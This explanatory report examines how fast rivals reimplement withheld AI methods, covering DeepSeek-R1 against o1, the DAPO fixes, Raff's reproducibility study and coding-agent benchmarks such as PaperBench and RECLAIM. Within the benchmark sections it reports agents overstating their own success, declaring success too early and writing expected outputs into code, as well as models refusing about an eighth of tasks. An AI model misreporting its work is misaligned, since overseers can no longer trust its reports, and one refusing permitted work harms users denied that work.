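Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the leading closed models. He measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a combined index to the day the open model's weights became public. For R1, that period runs from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, to 20 January 2025. The 130 days therefore measure R1's delay behind the preview, which was weaker than the full o1.

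DeepSeek compared R1 with a December 2024 version of o1 that was five weeks older than R1. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores.

| Test | o1, December version | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
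| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and contest programming, where software can check the answers. It was worse at science questions and much worse at recalling facts, which depends more on the base model.

### The allegation of copying

In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did, R1 would be weaker evidence that a rival can work out a withheld method on its own.

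DeepSeek denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged in its report that V3-Base's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. But DeepSeek said the data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so those pages could not have contained o1's reasoning.

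Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature that DeepSeek's denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replications showed that the method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

OpenAI made a more detailed accusation in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In the passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI accuses DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions and writing code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The quoted passages don't mention R1 or give dates for the alleged activity, so they make copying by DeepSeek more plausible in general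 but do not establish that R1 depended on it. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### TinyZero and Open-R1

DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1, but it withheld two things that anyone trying to reimplement the model would want.

| Artefact | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Reinforcement learning, no details | Algorithm, rewards and stages, with many settings missing at first |
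| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Public, for any use |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld, apart from samples |
| Reasoning texts | Summaries and a few examples | Visible in full |

The first rebuild to attract wide attention, TinyZero, appeared within days. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, led a group that applied R1-Zero's method to a number puzzle from the television game show Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The group reported spending less than $30. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstates the result, because the group reproduced the training method on one easily checked puzzle and its model was in no way equal to R1. The project does show that the basic idea works at a small scale and that a student could test it almost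 immediately.

Hugging Face attempted a fuller rebuild. In its launch post, *Open-R1*, it welcomed R1 but pointed out that DeepSeek "didn't release everything". The project page, *Open R1*, sets out three steps: matching the small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1, repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and repeating the whole sequence of training stages.

Hugging Face announced on 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release, that it had completed the first step. It had used R1 to generate 350,000 checked reasoning examples and trained a model with 7 billion weights on them. The model scored higher than DeepSeek's equivalent on AIME (52.7% against 51.3%) but lower on MATH-500 (89.0% against 93.5%). This step needed R1's weights, so it doesn't show that anyone could have rebuilt R1 from the paper. The project's page does not list the other two steps as complete.

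Even checking DeepSeek's scores took some guesswork. DeepSeek had averaged between 4 and 64 responses per question but had not said how many it used for each test. Hugging Face used 64 for AIME, 4 for MATH-500, 8 for GPQA Diamond and 16 for LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The expanded version of DeepSeek's report listed 64, 16, 64 and 8, so only the guess for AIME was right. For DeepSeek's distilled model with 70 billion weights, Hugging Face measured 63.0% on AIME, compared with the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported.

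### DAPO and the missing details

The best evidence that DeepSeek's description fell short comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published eight weeks after R1's release. DeepSeek had reported an AIME score of 47% after applying R1-Zero's method to a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Yu and colleagues started from the same model with a plain version of GRPO and reached 30%, a difference of about five of the exam's 30 questions.

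They found several faults. The model's responses to a question became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring other ways to solve it. The program also penalised responses that it had cut off at the length limit, even when the reasoning up to that point was sound. Yu and colleagues added their fixes one at a time:

| Version | What changed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Nothing | 30% |
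| + overlong filtering | Training ignores responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | The upper limit on ρ rises from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | The penalty grows gradually as a response nears the limit | 41% |
| + token-level loss | Every token counts equally, so long responses have more influence | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | The program replaces questions that the model always or never gets right | 50% |
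| DeepSeek's own run | | 47% |

The last fix brought the largest gain. It addresses the problem in the worked example, where a question yields no information if all its responses get the same reward. Clip-Higher helps the model explore. Under the usual limit, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, but the limit has no effect on a token whose probability is already 0.9. Unusual reasoning steps therefore stay rare while familiar ones come to dominate.

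Yu and colleagues tested the fixes in only one order, so each gain may depend on the fixes before it. A one-point gain is also less than one exam question. The overall rise of 20 points is much stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and cited seven other papers as signs that other researchers were having similar trouble. Two of those papers date from 2024, before R1 existed, so they cannot describe attempts to reproduce it.

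DeepSeek partly confirmed the suspicion that September. In the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the clip setting for R1's first round of reinforcement learning as ε = 10. They called this setting crucial and warned that a lower value could make the model worse. At ε = 10, one update could raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.11. DeepSeek had evidently met the same problem as Yu and colleagues and loosened the limit far more.

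DeepSeek's run on the Qwen model also used twice the learning rate of Yu and colleagues' run and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, compared with their 20,480. These settings, rather than missing techniques, may therefore explain some of the original 17-point gap. The effect was the same for someone working from the January description, who had to find good values themselves.

The details DeepSeek left out made a real difference to the result, but their absence delayed a capable group by eight weeks at most. Yu and colleagues matched only DeepSeek's small experiment; R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME. They rewarded correct answers without giving the model another model's reasoning to imitate, which supports Tunstall's view that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's examples.

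Yu and colleagues released their data and their training code, which was built on verl, a free reinforcement-learning framework. Other developers could then adopt the fixes with little effort. *AgentMath* (2025), which presents a model that solves maths problems using software tools, describes two of DAPO's changes, the higher clip limit and the removal of the drift penalty, in one sentence.

### What rivals learn from a demonstration

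DeepSeek developed its algorithm, GRPO, independently of o1. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for maths, and Song was later a core contributor to R1. DeepSeek therefore had an experienced team and a working algorithm, and it soon had a strong base model of its own.

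However, that earlier gain was only five points. OpenAI's announcement showed that much larger gains were possible and that accuracy kept rising as training continued. A company with a promising but modest result could conclude that it was worth training for thousands of steps and letting the model write very long responses. Howard had suggested in 2019 that showing that a technology is possible is often the hard part, and Cottier estimated that GPT-3 brought rivals' work forward by about six months.

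It is unclear when DeepSeek began its long training runs, or whether o1 prompted them. The main runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total on 512 chips, so DeepSeek could have started well after September and still finished by January. Google, Alibaba and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI also announced reasoning models by the end of January 2025. According to Yu and colleagues, none of these companies had revealed a full recipe. They may all have followed OpenAI's lead or already been working on similar ideas. Either way, keeping the method secret did not hold off capable rivals for long.

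Groups with fewer resources benefited more from DeepSeek's paper than from OpenAI's demonstration. A company working from the demonstration alone needed a strong base model, researchers who could guess the method and enough chips to test their guesses. After DeepSeek published the algorithm and rewards, a student could try them for the price of a meal. Sun told Nature in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

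## Conference papers rebuilt by people and by coding agents

GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and o1 were famous enough to attract well-funded groups that kept working on replications until they had something comparable. Most machine-learning papers get no such attention. They are a better test of whether a skilled reader can turn a published description into working code, because researchers can choose a sample in advance and count failures as well as successes.

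### Raff's 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff tried to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He published the results in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. He used standard libraries for common operations but wrote each new method himself. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before his own implementation succeeded, and any by a friend, colleague or adviser.

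Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway in what counted as confirming a claim:

- A claimed speed-up had to be of the right order of magnitude. If a paper reported a 700-fold gain, 300-fold was enough.
- If a paper compared its method with others, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree.
- As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published numbers.

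By these rules he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. He also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to success. Readability had the strongest relationship, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had implemented all of it. That measure is partly circular, since a paper with a missing detail is likely to need more readings. Papers that stated their hyperparameters were reproduced more often, and the amount of computing a paper needed was also related to success.

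Other results surprised Raff, as he writes in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. Papers with fewer equations per page were easier to reproduce, and papers with no pseudocode did as well as those with detailed pseudocode. Only papers with terse pseudocode, whose steps refer to other parts of the paper, did worse. Code release was at best a weak predictor of whether he could reproduce a paper. He wasn't using the released code, so this result means only that authors who share code do not necessarily write more complete papers.

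Raff's success rate differed most strikingly between papers whose authors answered his questions and papers whose authors did not. He emailed 50 authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Authors may be keener to answer questions about work they know is sound, so the replies may not explain the whole gap. But one success in 24 suggests that when a careful reader gets stuck on a paper, the missing information usually can't be worked out from the text.

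Raff's success in reproducing a paper was not related to the year it was published or the year he first tried it, although TensorFlow and PyTorch both appeared during his study. This is weak evidence about the effect of frameworks, because he counted successes rather than hours and much of his code went into his own library. His results also reflect his own strengths. He reproduced none of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness that he tried, but he does not conclude that those fields are irreproducible. He regards his success rate as a lower bound.

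### What papers leave out

Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to unstated details. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, cite Henderson and colleagues (2018) as evidence that implementation choices and hyperparameters can change a result even when the description of the algorithm stays the same. In a recent example, the DAPO team's plain version of DeepSeek's method scored 17 points below the published figure.

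Hans and Bilionis also measured how much missing details in a paper can affect the results. They had a coding agent rebuild the same papers three times each, with the same instructions and no access to the original code. One paper uses a neural network to recover the coefficients of a fluid flow equation from data. The agent's error for one coefficient was 7.3% in the first run, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. Papers often omit the random seeds, the sampled training points and the state of the optimiser, so the agent had to choose these itself in each run. All three errors were within the accuracy readers would expect from the paper, but a stricter test would have passed some runs and failed others.

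Released code could settle such questions, and most authors now release some. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A third came with code, data and weights, and another 44% with code and data but no weights. Another 13% had public data but no code. The remaining tenth either had no experiments or depended on something that outsiders could not get. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) found code for a similar share, 87 of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with experiments.

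That code is often incomplete. Iversen and colleagues had an AI agent trace each paper's results to the code that produced them. The agent found code for every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. It listed 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper. Most were missing code or places where the code did not do what the paper described. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong and another 8% trivial. Someone who has only the paper may therefore rebuild a method that differs from the one the authors ran.

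### Agents working from the paper alone

PaperBench, a test published in 2025, measures whether a coding agent can reimplement papers as Raff did. The agent gets one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, without the authors' code, and has to write a program, run the experiments and obtain the paper's results. The original authors helped to break each paper into a hierarchy of requirements, and a language model grades the agent's work against them, so an agent can earn credit for a correct component even if the final result is wrong.

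In 2025 the best agent earned 21% of the available credit. Machine-learning PhDs from leading universities, given 48 hours, earned 41%.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, spring 2026) reports newer scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using the company's Codex tool, scored 29%. The researchers' own system reached 34% with GLM-5, a Chinese model. The system divides the work among specialised agents, which keep plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files so that later agents can see what has already failed. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 24 hours.

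The gain since 2025 looks modest, but the scores are not strictly comparable because Chen and colleagues used a newer model to grade the work. Scores also vary widely around the average. GPT-5.5 earned 57% on one paper and 1.5% on another. The leading laboratories have released several stronger models since then.

### RECLAIM and the effect of missing code

PaperBench withholds the code for every paper, so it cannot show how much the code would have helped. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM, published in September 2026, to measure this. They chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, about a third from each level of release, and gave the agents whatever the authors had published.

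For each paper, the researchers set one target number in advance, taken from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. One paper, for example, presents a way to adapt an image-recognition model without computing gradients. The agent has to reach 79.42% accuracy on satellite photographs, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself. Each agent gets as much chip time as the researchers estimated it would need, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100.

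| Released by the authors | Left for the agent to do | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers in RECLAIM | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 33% | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 44% | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the code, then do the rest | 13% | 33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, had the best score in the first two groups. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best score in the third, where DeepSeek's model scored 12%. The first two groups were more common at the conference than the third, so their rates matter more. Weighting the results by how common each kind of release is gives DeepSeek's model an overall rate of about 30% of papers.

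All four agents did worst on papers without code, succeeding in 13 of 132 attempts combined. Their most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 total attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. Of those 63 attempts, 38 were on papers without code. In another 46 attempts, the agent ran the wrong experiment. In successful attempts, agents that had to rebuild a component usually tested it against a number from the paper before using chip time on it.

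The coding agents rarely failed for lack of computing power. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance. On the papers that needed the most computing power, the agents used 6% of the available chip time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. They mostly gave up or declared success too early.

The failures among papers with everything released are harder to explain. Earlier tests had suggested that agents could rerun published code almost perfectly, but one of those tests, CORE-Bench, was deliberately limited to papers whose code worked. RECLAIM's agents had to work with releases as published. For seven papers, the settings in the released files differed from those in the paper. Some agents could not install old packages on the cluster's unusual processors. In 38 attempts, most of them on papers with released weights or code, several models were available and the agent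 measured the wrong one.

### How far to trust the comparison

The three groups in RECLAIM contain different papers, so missing code may not account for the whole drop from 41% to 15%. Authors who release no code may also write less complete descriptions or work on methods that are harder to rebuild. For DeepSeek's model, the gap between papers with everything and papers without code is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between papers with and without weights could be. Three of the four agents earned slightly higher average grades when they had to train the model themselves.

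Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, avoided this problem by removing code from the same papers. Their test, AutoExperiment, uses four papers that other researchers had already reproduced. They deleted one to five functions, each about 26 lines long, from a paper's code and asked an agent to write them again from the paper's description and rerun the experiments. The results had to come within 5% of those from the original code.

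The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models almost never succeeded. The papers were the same throughout, so the missing code must have caused the drop.

Much of that fall follows from multiplying probabilities. If an agent gets one function right 36.5% of the time, and success on one doesn't affect the next, it will get two right about 13% of the time (0.365 × 0.365). The measured figure is only a little lower. An agent that got each function right 95% of the time would get five right 77% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability on single functions can produce a large gain on whole papers. Kim and colleagues used models from early 2025 and limited each attempt to a dollar of model computing, so their percentages are out of date even if the pattern holds.

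Salunkhe and colleagues also did not test frontier models in RECLAIM, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Each agent tried each paper only once. The agents may also have seen the released code during training, which would inflate the scores for papers with code.

### Partial and full reproductions

Wu, Tu and colleagues published that test in *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026). Its 93 tasks come from physics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics rather than machine-learning conferences. In each task, an agent reads a paper and recreates a key experiment in specialist simulation software, such as a program for designing antennas. The graders then delete the agent's results, rerun its program from scratch and score only the new output.

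The partial score is the average share of requirements that an agent met. A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent scored above 90% on it.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7.5% |

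The two Fable models refused about an eighth of the tasks, and Opus 5 did those instead. The last row is a slightly later version of RECLAIM's strongest agent. GPT-6-Astra fully reproduced nearly twice as many tasks as that agent, so the leading models would probably also do much better than RECLAIM's published rates.

Even the best agents usually completed most of a task but not all of it. Wu and colleagues tested ten models, and there were 71 tasks that none of them fully reproduced. GPT-6-Astra earned 73% of the credit for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. In 304 attempts, an agent scored at least 80% on both setting up and running the scientific model, but only 53 of those attempts counted as full reproductions. On one task, GPT-6-Astra simulated a device that passes light between an optical fibre and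 a chip, and got full credit for running the simulation but only 42% for the conclusions.

Hans and Bilionis report much better results. Their agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, rebuilt four papers that apply machine learning to scientific equations. In all 12 runs, it matched every result it had set out to reproduce, 158 in total. Each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. The agent worked within a system that required it to list the paper's claims, record every experiment and link each result to the code behind it. The system automatically prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

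However, the agent chose its own standard for each claim. Hans and Bilionis therefore applied a fixed standard to the results that could be expressed as a single number, and 37 of 39 passed. The agent had accepted the other two as matches, although the error in one was nearly five times the permitted limit. At least three of the four papers are well known in their field and several years old, so the model may have learned from other people's versions of the same methods. The study shows that a frontier agent with good record-keeping can rebuild some papers completely, but not how often this would work on a random sample.

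### ICML 2026

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce a large share of the papers from that year's ICML. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to have an agent attempt a paper and to publish a log of what happened. Hugging Face gave the first 750 applicants $20 each for chip time. It told the agents to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released nothing, and to label as a "toy" any experiment they had scaled down for lack of resources.

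According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge reached these verdicts:

- For 51% of the papers, at least one claim held up.
- For 266 papers, or 12%, every claim that the participants examined did.
- For 23%, at least one claim appeared false or open to dispute.
- For 242 papers, separate attempts led to opposite conclusions.

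Many of the other attempts were inconclusive because the agents lacked the authors' files or tested the method at too small a scale. The exercise also uncovered real mistakes, including a flawed theorem and a program whose loss function differed from the one in its paper. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them. But some of the supposed refutations were wrong, and people had to review the agents' work to discover this.

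The company SAI used its own agents to audit the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, less than 1% of submissions. 程 (2026) says in a Chinese news report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, that 92 of them had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of those papers, and more than 40% in 34. Four papers depended on models that their owners had since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Another paper claimed that only 0.77% of a model's weights were trained, but the figure for the model its authors released was 6.31%.

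Raff's pass mark of 75% was close to SAI's 80%, and he reached it for nearly two-thirds of the papers he tried to reproduce. The comparison does not show that machine-learning research has become less reliable. Raff chose topics that interested him, while SAI's agents had to take whatever papers the conference had chosen. He could also return to a difficult paper for years, and most of the methods he worked on needed far less computing than today's. A failed attempt by an agent is also weak evidence against a paper, as the overturned refutations show.

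### The price of code and the price of checking it

Agents have made a first attempt at a paper very cheap.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| One attempt in RECLAIM, including chip time | $12 |
| One confirmed success in RECLAIM, including the failures | $66 |
| One PaperBench attempt by GPT-5.5 | $33 |
| One PaperBench attempt by Chen and colleagues' system with GLM-5 | $12 |
| Grading one PaperBench attempt | about $42 |
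| Fully reproducing a typical paper in SAI's audit | about $8,900 |

At $50 an hour, 48 hours of a PhD's time would cost $2,400. GPT-5.5 did roughly 70% as well for a seventieth of that cost. A reader can now get a draft implementation of a described method overnight for less than the price of a textbook. Withheld code is therefore much less of an obstacle to someone who wants such a draft than it was in Raff's day, at least when the method is small enough to test cheaply.

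The last figure in the table comes from Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), which adds that 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. The table's figure is much higher than RECLAIM's, probably because SAI counted all of a paper's experiments, while RECLAIM's designers picked the cheapest adequate experiment and capped the chip time at about $190. Agents reduce the cost of writing the program, but not the amount of computing the experiments need.

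Deciding whether an attempt has succeeded is now often the harder part, and the agents' own reports are unreliable. In RECLAIM, agents reported 128 successes, but the audit confirmed 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek's model reported 19 and had 27. Kim and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. In their tests, 29% of runs recovered from an early crash and produced code that ran, but only 19% ended with correct code. When GPT-4o made five attempts at the same function, at least one was correct 48% of the time, compared with 35% for a single attempt. Asking the model to pick its best attempt captured only part of that gain.

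Having a PaperBench attempt graded independently costs more than either of the attempts in the table. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) paid researchers with or studying for PhDs £150 to rank a handful of agents' attempts to recreate figures from papers. Grading needs this much care because a program can produce a convincing figure without carrying out the method. Falck and colleagues also trained a small model to direct GPT-5.5's work, and it did better than GPT-5.5 alone. It was more likely to implement the mechanism a paper described, instead of writing the expected output into the program, and to shrink an experiment in a way that still tested the claim.

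Automated checking of papers is improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many known errors language models could find in papers that evaluate government policies. The best models found about 30% in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026, and the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the manual work of preparing a test of how well agents check machine learning papers, by taking its examples of faults from problems that people reported on the web pages for papers' code.

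Finding an error in a finished paper or program is easier than confirming that a new program is right, because someone who finds an error can point to it. An agent working from a paper doesn't have the original outputs to test its code against, as someone porting a model does. If its final number doesn't match the paper's, the mistake may be in the paper rather than the code. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell which of those failures were the agent's fault, because no person had reproduced the same papers on the same machines.

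## What withholding an idea, description, code, weights or data protects

The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold 3 and similar systems withheld different things, and outsiders took between four months and nearly two years to match these systems. Costs in the table cover computing only. "Same day" means a programmer started a public attempt that day, whether or not the code was correct.

| System | Published at first | Withheld | Time to code | Time to an equal model | Cost of the rebuild | Who rebuilt it |
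|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, smallest model | Training code, data, larger models | 4 months at most | 6 months | About $50,000 | Two master's students with donated chips |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | Code, data, weights | About 7 months for a first attempt | 7 months in private, 23 in public | $6 million for the public model, including trials | DeepMind in private, Meta in public |
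| DALL-E, January 2021 | Blog post, later a paper and the image compressor | Main network, training code, data | Same day | Under 5 months, roughly equal | Not reported | Tsinghua University |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Paper | Code, weights, data | Same day | 4.5 months to a rival using another method, 6 to match its score | $320,000 to $600,000 | Stability AI, LMU Munich and Runway |
| Imagen, May 2022 | Paper with some pseudocode | Code, weights, about half the data | Same day | 11 months, by one measure | Not reported | A group at Stability AI |
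| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper, full pseudocode, settings | Code, weights | Under 4 months | 4 months on common tests | Not reported | Baidu, Chai Discovery |
| o1, September 2024 | Results and the general approach | Everything else | 4 months for a toy version | 4 months in maths and programming | $294,000, plus about $6 million for the base model | DeepSeek |

Code and an equal model arrived almost together for AlphaFold 3, which needed public data and modest computing. They were furthest apart for GPT-3.

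### A simple model of delay

Rebuilding a model is a set of tasks, and a large group can do several at once. Some people write the code while others collect data and find chips, but training cannot start until they have all finished. In its simplest form:

time to an equal model = wait before anyone starts + longest of (code, data, chips) + training and testing

Withholding an artefact makes one task longer. It delays the model only if that task ends up as the longest.

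Suppose a group starts immediately and already has chips. Writing the code would take two weeks, collecting the data six months, and training and testing one month.

| What the developer withholds | Preparation | Time to an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | 1 month |
| Weights and code | 2 weeks | 1.5 months |
| Weights and data | 6 months | 7 months |
| Weights, code and data | 6 months | 7 months |

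Withholding the code adds two weeks if the data are public and no time if they are not. If someone else publishes a suitable dataset after two months, the last two totals fall to three months. If another company releases an equally good model of a different design after two months, people who just want a model of that quality wait two months, regardless of what the first developer withheld.

The model underestimates how much withheld code delays small groups. Two students have to write the code and then collect the data, so withheld code delays them by the full two weeks. Similarly, Cottier estimates that missing code for GPT-3 delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI's part-time volunteers by about two months.

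It also assumes that the code works. If the group finds a silent error only after training, it has to train again, which adds a month in this example. Connor Leahy's rebuild of GPT-2 failed in roughly this way. Withholding code can therefore delay a group by more than the time it takes to write a replacement.

The delay before anyone starts reimplementing a model can be longer than the work itself. Meta's open equivalent of GPT-3 came out 23 months after the original, and Meta didn't start work on it until nearly 17 of those months had passed.

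Withholding weights probably delays a capable actor the longest. Withholding the knowledge that a method works and a full description of it ranks next. Withholding code or data usually delays them the least, and the order of those two depends on the field. This ranking is rough because developers tend to withhold several things at once, and no case isolates the effect of one.

### Weights

Weights contain the result of a training run that somebody else has paid for. Publishing them gives users an equal model immediately, with no need to train it or do any of the other work. Users also need very little skill: Hugging Face took about three days to port BERT, and after that a programmer could load it by typing its name. Without the weights, someone who has the description, code and data still needs chips to train the model.

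GPT-3 is the best example of what withholding weights protects. Until Meta released OPT-175B, most people could use a model like GPT-3 only through a company's online service, which could limit how much they generated and how they fine-tuned the model.

Imagen is the best counterexample, because anyone could download Stable Diffusion three months after Google announced it.

Withholding weights mainly keeps a model from people who could not have trained one themselves. Leading laboratories gain less than the public when weights are published. Cottier thought that OPT-175B and BLOOM, released about two years after GPT-3, did little to help Google or DeepMind, which already had better models. He estimated that the two releases would speed up progress on applying language models to particular tasks by about two weeks.

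### The knowledge that a method works

Keeping a result secret can preserve a laboratory's lead, as happened with a gas laser in the 1960s. Physicists in many countries were trying to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much above half that pressure, and the laboratory had been running its laser in secret for two years. In *The TEA Set*, a sociologist's study of how the technique spread, Collins (1974) found that seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to by the summer of 1971.

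Nuclear weapons spread in a similar way. *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie's book of essays on technology, includes a study he wrote with Graham Spinardi of how countries learned to build them. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until the American bombs of 1945 proved that such a weapon could be built, and then made it a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb.

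In AI, GPT-3 is again the best evidence that revealing an idea speeds up rivals. Cottier thinks it brought forward their work on larger language models by about six months. The best counterexample is o1, because DeepSeek already had the algorithm behind R1 and may have needed little prompting. Collins found something similar with lasers, where a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version.

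This knowledge is also hard to keep secret, because a company cannot sell a model without showing people what it can do. Even unreleased models become known. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a news report on models the two companies had not released.

A company can reveal a result and still hide the idea behind it. The best argument for doing so is the transformer, which Google described in 2017 and which OpenAI and others used to build their language models. The Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, as saying that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid for it. But rivals often have an adequate idea of their own. The Munich researchers behind Stable Diffusion, for example, had published their method before OpenAI announced DALL-E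 2.

### Descriptions and tacit knowledge

OpenAI described only the general approach behind o1, while DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaFold 3. Others matched the main results of each system after about four months. The systems are too different for a close comparison, but withholding the details clearly did not give OpenAI a lead of years.

The details in a description still save money. Finding good hyperparameters requires training many trial models, and Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published settings saved a group copying it about 8% of its computing, or $440,000, with a range of 1% to 20%. The details missing from DeepSeek's first description of R1 delayed a capable group by up to eight weeks.

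Rebuilders need some knowledge that nobody has written down, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is a common example, because most riders could not explain how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, traces the concept to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

In Collins's classic laser study, nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser.

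In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives one reason for the failures. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

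The experts themselves did not always know what mattered. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly using templates and a file, and an American group built one using pieces of aluminium banister rail.

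Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the laboratory published enough to prove it had succeeded but too little for anyone to repeat the work. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about some of the important points. An outsider may be unable to tell a deliberate omission from tacit knowledge.

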